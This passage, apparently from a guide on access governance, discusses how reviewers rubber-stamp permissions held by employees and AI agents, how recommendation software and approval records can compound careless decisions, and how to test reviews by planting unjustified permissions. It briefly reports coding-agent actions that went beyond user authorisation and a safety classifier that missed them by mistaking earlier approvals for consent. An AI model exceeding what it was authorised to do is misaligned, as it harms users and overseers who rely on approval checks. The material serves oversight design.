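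The decisions themselves give firmer evidence. Kern and his co-authors wrote software that learned how each reviewer decides, then flagged "keep" decisions that the other reviewers would probably not have made. Among 36,181 decisions about one application, it flagged 33, and experts confirmed that 30 were wrong. In one case, a system administrator had kept some access for two employees who had left the company. Their manager knew they had gone and had removed the rest. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too hastily. The researchers set the software to flag only the most likely errors, so 30 is a minimum and can't be used to calculate an error rate.

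Most evidence about AI agents comes from the prompts that ask a user to approve an agent's next action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither article describes how the company counted approvals, so the difference may not be a trend.

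To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

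The 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a sponsor would catch in a periodic review. A user prompted during a task is busy, sees one command and wants to get on with the work, whereas a sponsor has weeks to look things up and decides on access that will last for months. The decline during a session is more relevant, because a sponsor with 200 items also answers the same question repeatedly, nearly always with yes. The format of the question may also matter, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts work. Many probably just want something built differently, but they at least read the plan.

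### Recommendations by software

Software can shorten reviews by recommending an answer for each item, as Microsoft's Access Review Agent did in a chat window. Manmeet Bawa (2025) announced the agent's public preview in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance* and promised faster, more confident decisions and less rubber-stamping, but gave no measurements.

The product is no longer available. Microsoft announced that it was reassessing the preview because of customer feedback. It said it would remove the preview on 27 March 2026 and would not make the agent generally available. It plans to apply what it learned to its ordinary access reviews. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records that Microsoft deleted the agent's pages on 1 April. A Microsoft training page still described the agent as available in June, so that page is unreliable for planning reviews. Entra's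 simpler built-in recommendations remained in the documentation.

The agent's signals are still worth examining, because other products use similar ones. A fixed scoring formula produced each recommendation, and a language model then wrote the explanation. All the signals were designed for human users:

| Signal | What it can show about an employee | What it shows about the shop's support agent |
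|---|---|---|
| Recent sign-ins | Whether she still uses the account | Little, since it signs in every night |
| Similar users' access | Whether her access is unusual | Little, if it has no comparable peers |
| Account status and employment end date | Whether she has left | Only whether the account is switched on |
| A job change in the past 30 days | Whether her old access still fits | Nothing about a new model or new instructions |
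| Earlier decisions and access requests | Whether someone has approved the access before | The same, including careless approvals |

One careless approval can lead to others when reviewers are shown earlier decisions. Suppose a colleague renews the refund permission without examining it. At the next review, the software lists that renewal as a reason to approve, and Priya agrees. At the review after that, the software can list two approvals, although nobody has examined the permission. Oleria's *Access reviews are broken, but they don't have to stay that way* describes another product that shows reviewers past decisions on an item.

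Some arithmetic shows how little the second approval may be worth. Say 30% of the permissions under review are unjustified, and reviewers catch 40% of those and never remove a justified one. After one approval, the chance that a permission is unjustified is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7} \approx 20\%$$

A second, independent approval would lower it to 13%. If the second reviewer only followed the first, it is still 20%.

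Kern and his co-authors had this problem with the first version of their own software. It judged nearly every "keep" decision correct, largely because it had learned from decisions that were almost all "keep". They had to give more weight to predictions based on reviewers who had decided many similar cases. Anthropic describes a related error in the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent, such as the approval of a similar action. An organisation can reduce such errors by letting software count an earlier approval only if the record contains evidence for it and the agent's configuration hasn't changed since.

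### Faster decisions or better ones?

In a study with 340 participants, Jaferian and colleagues compared a redesigned review screen with two commercial systems. The redesign made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks. Accuracy improved in one task and got worse in another.

The closest study of recommendations is the experiment by Baumer and colleagues. They gave 102 students a one-page description of an invented marketing department and asked each to keep or remove 160 permissions, of which 80 were unjustified. One group started with no answers selected, one with "keep" selected for every item and one with "remove". The counts in this table follow from the averages in the paper:

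| Answer selected in advance | Average time | Unjustified permissions removed, of 80 | Justified permissions removed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 60 | 8 |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 59 | 7 |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 64 | 13 |

Preselecting an answer saved time, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. When "remove" was preselected, participants removed more permissions, both justified and unjustified. They still changed the answer to "keep" for an average of about 16 of the 80 unjustified permissions.

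These students had all the facts on one page, and nobody's work would stop if they made a mistake. Their preselected answers came without reasons and were the same for every item. A recommendation that varies from item to item and comes with a fluent explanation may influence people more, whether it is right or wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that good recommendations improve decisions, but a supplier who claims that they do should be able to show better decisions as well as time saved.

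Software may do better when the danger is visible in the request itself. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. A similar check could put the riskiest permissions at the top of Priya's list, but she couldn't use it to find out whether the shop has started sending broken kettles to a claims service.

### Measures and what they can hide

A manager or an auditor can calculate several measures from the review's records. Each is more useful for deciding where to look than for grading the review:

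| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share answered | Absent or overloaded reviewers | Answers of "Don't know", and approvals without thought |
| Share removed or narrowed | Reviewers who never change anything | Whether the right permissions changed |
| Time per decision | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the entry | Work done before opening the list, or a page left open over lunch |
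| Share of renewals with complete evidence | Renewals with no log, test or named source | Text copied from last time, or evidence about an earlier model |
| Removals later reversed | Removals of permissions that somebody needed | Needed permissions that nobody managed to get back |
| Permissions renewed repeatedly without use | Renewals out of habit | Emergency permissions, gaps in the log, and permissions that the agent uses needlessly |

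Baumer and colleagues found no overall link between how long participants took and how well they did. But the six who finished in six minutes or less, about two seconds per item, scored 77% on the paper's accuracy measure, against an average of 91%. Removing nothing would have scored 87%. Six people are too few to set a firm threshold, but someone should follow up with a reviewer who renews 160 permissions in six minutes.

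How to count reversals depends on the product. Okta's *Security access reviews* explains that a reviewer can restore access they revoked earlier in the same review, as long as it is still open. A report that compares only final decisions with later requests would miss these reversals. A few reversals are healthy, because if nobody ever asks for access back, reviewers may be removing only permissions that are obviously unused.

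The removal rate is the easiest figure to misread. Here are three invented reviews of 100 permissions each:

| Review | Unjustified permissions | Permissions removed | Of those, unjustified | Removal rate | Share of unjustified permissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5% | 25% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5% | 100% |
| C | 20 | 20 | 8 | 20% | 40% |

A and B have the same removal rate, but A's reviewers missed 15 unjustified permissions and B's missed none. C's reviewers removed 12 permissions that people needed and missed 12 that they should have removed, even though C looks the strictest. A target for removals would make reviews worse, because a reviewer can meet it by removing harmless permissions and keeping the contentious ones.

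To tell these reviews apart, someone has to know how many permissions were unjustified. An auditor can estimate this by investigating a random sample of renewals from scratch, which is slow. The alternative is to deliberately include some unjustified permissions in the review.

### Planting permissions in a review

The shop tested its refund monitor by planting bad refunds, and a seeded test checks reviewers in the same way, with permissions already known to be unjustified. Suppose the organisation plants 20 and reviewers remove 8. The detection rate is 40%, but 20 is a small number and luck plays a part. The usual 95% interval runs from the lowest detection rate at which 8 or more catches would still happen 2.5% of the time to the highest at which 8 or fewer would. If X is the number caught out of 20 and p is the true detection rate,

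$$P(X \ge 8 \mid p = 0.19) \approx P(X \le 8 \mid p = 0.64) \approx 0.025$$

so the interval is roughly 19% to 64%. The reviewers might be catching one unjustified permission in five or nearly two in three. Even the top of the range means that they miss more than a third. If the detection rate stayed the same and four such reviews produced 32 catches out of 80, the interval would shrink to roughly 29% to 52%.

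The result also gives a rough estimate of how many unjustified permissions remain. If reviewers removed 30 real ones at a detection rate of 40%, there were about 75 to begin with, and about 45 remain. Across the whole interval, the number remaining ranges from about 17 to 128. This estimate works only if the planted entries are as hard to spot as real ones. If all twenty were labelled "old test account, unused since 2019", even a careless reviewer would catch them, and the measured detection rate would be too high.

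The best source of entries is therefore the organisation's own past removals, with the names and dates changed. At the shop, one might be a newsletter agent's permission to read customers' addresses after the newsletter has ended. Two people who aren't reviewers should agree beforehand that each entry is unjustified, and the reviewer must be able to discover this from the evidence she normally has. Because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score, the organisation should also choose 20 real permissions that it knows people need and count how many the reviewers remove.

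The entries should be spread across many reviewers. If one careless person receives 12 of the 20, the result mostly reflects that person's performance, and the interval is too narrow. One entry per reviewer is enough to assess the review as a whole, but not to assess any individual reviewer.

### Running the test safely

The test must never give an agent access that it shouldn't have. In Anthropic's study, only the wording on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it. The equivalent in an access review is an entry that grants no working permission. If the access system can list only real access, the administrator can create a dummy agent with no credentials and put it in a group that has access only to an empty folder.

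Someone outside the review should keep a list of the planted entries and take those entries out before the system applies the results. Otherwise a renewal might create a real grant, or a removal might delete a real permission with a similar name. Afterwards that person should mark the decisions as tests, so that recommendation software doesn't count them as earlier approvals. The security team also needs a contact who knows about the test, because a good reviewer may report a planted entry as an incident.

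The organisation should tell reviewers that some reviews contain test entries, but not which reviews or which entries. It should promise to publish only totals and not to discipline anyone for missing a test entry, and should check that promise with whoever represents the staff. Reviewers who fear a trap can protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, which would interrupt work across the company.

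### After a poor result

The organisation should use the misses to decide what to change. If reviewers caught 6 of the 10 entries in the first half of their lists and only 2 of the 10 in the second half, the lists may be too long, although 20 entries are too few to prove it. The organisation could send each reviewer 20 items a month instead of 200 a year, or group items so that one question covers all of a retired agent's access.

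If nearly every reviewer misses the same entry, the problem is probably its name or evidence, and the owner should rewrite the description around what the agent can do, such as "can send money to any customer". If reviewers miss what a colleague would have known, as the administrator did with the employees who had left, the organisation is asking the wrong person. If the software recommended "keep" for most of the missed entries, the organisation should hide its recommendations until the reviewer has given a first answer.

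Training won't help a reviewer who approves because a wrong removal would be her fault alone. Her manager can take responsibility for removals that follow the agreed process, and the administrator can make those removals quick to reverse.

The organisation should repeat the test with new entries, but one better score wouldn't prove that reviews had improved, because a rise from 8 catches to 12 out of 20 could easily be luck. Meanwhile, the estimated 45 unjustified permissions are still in force. A second reviewer who can't see the first one's answers should recheck the renewals before the next scheduled review, starting with permissions to move money, delete data or approve other accounts' access.
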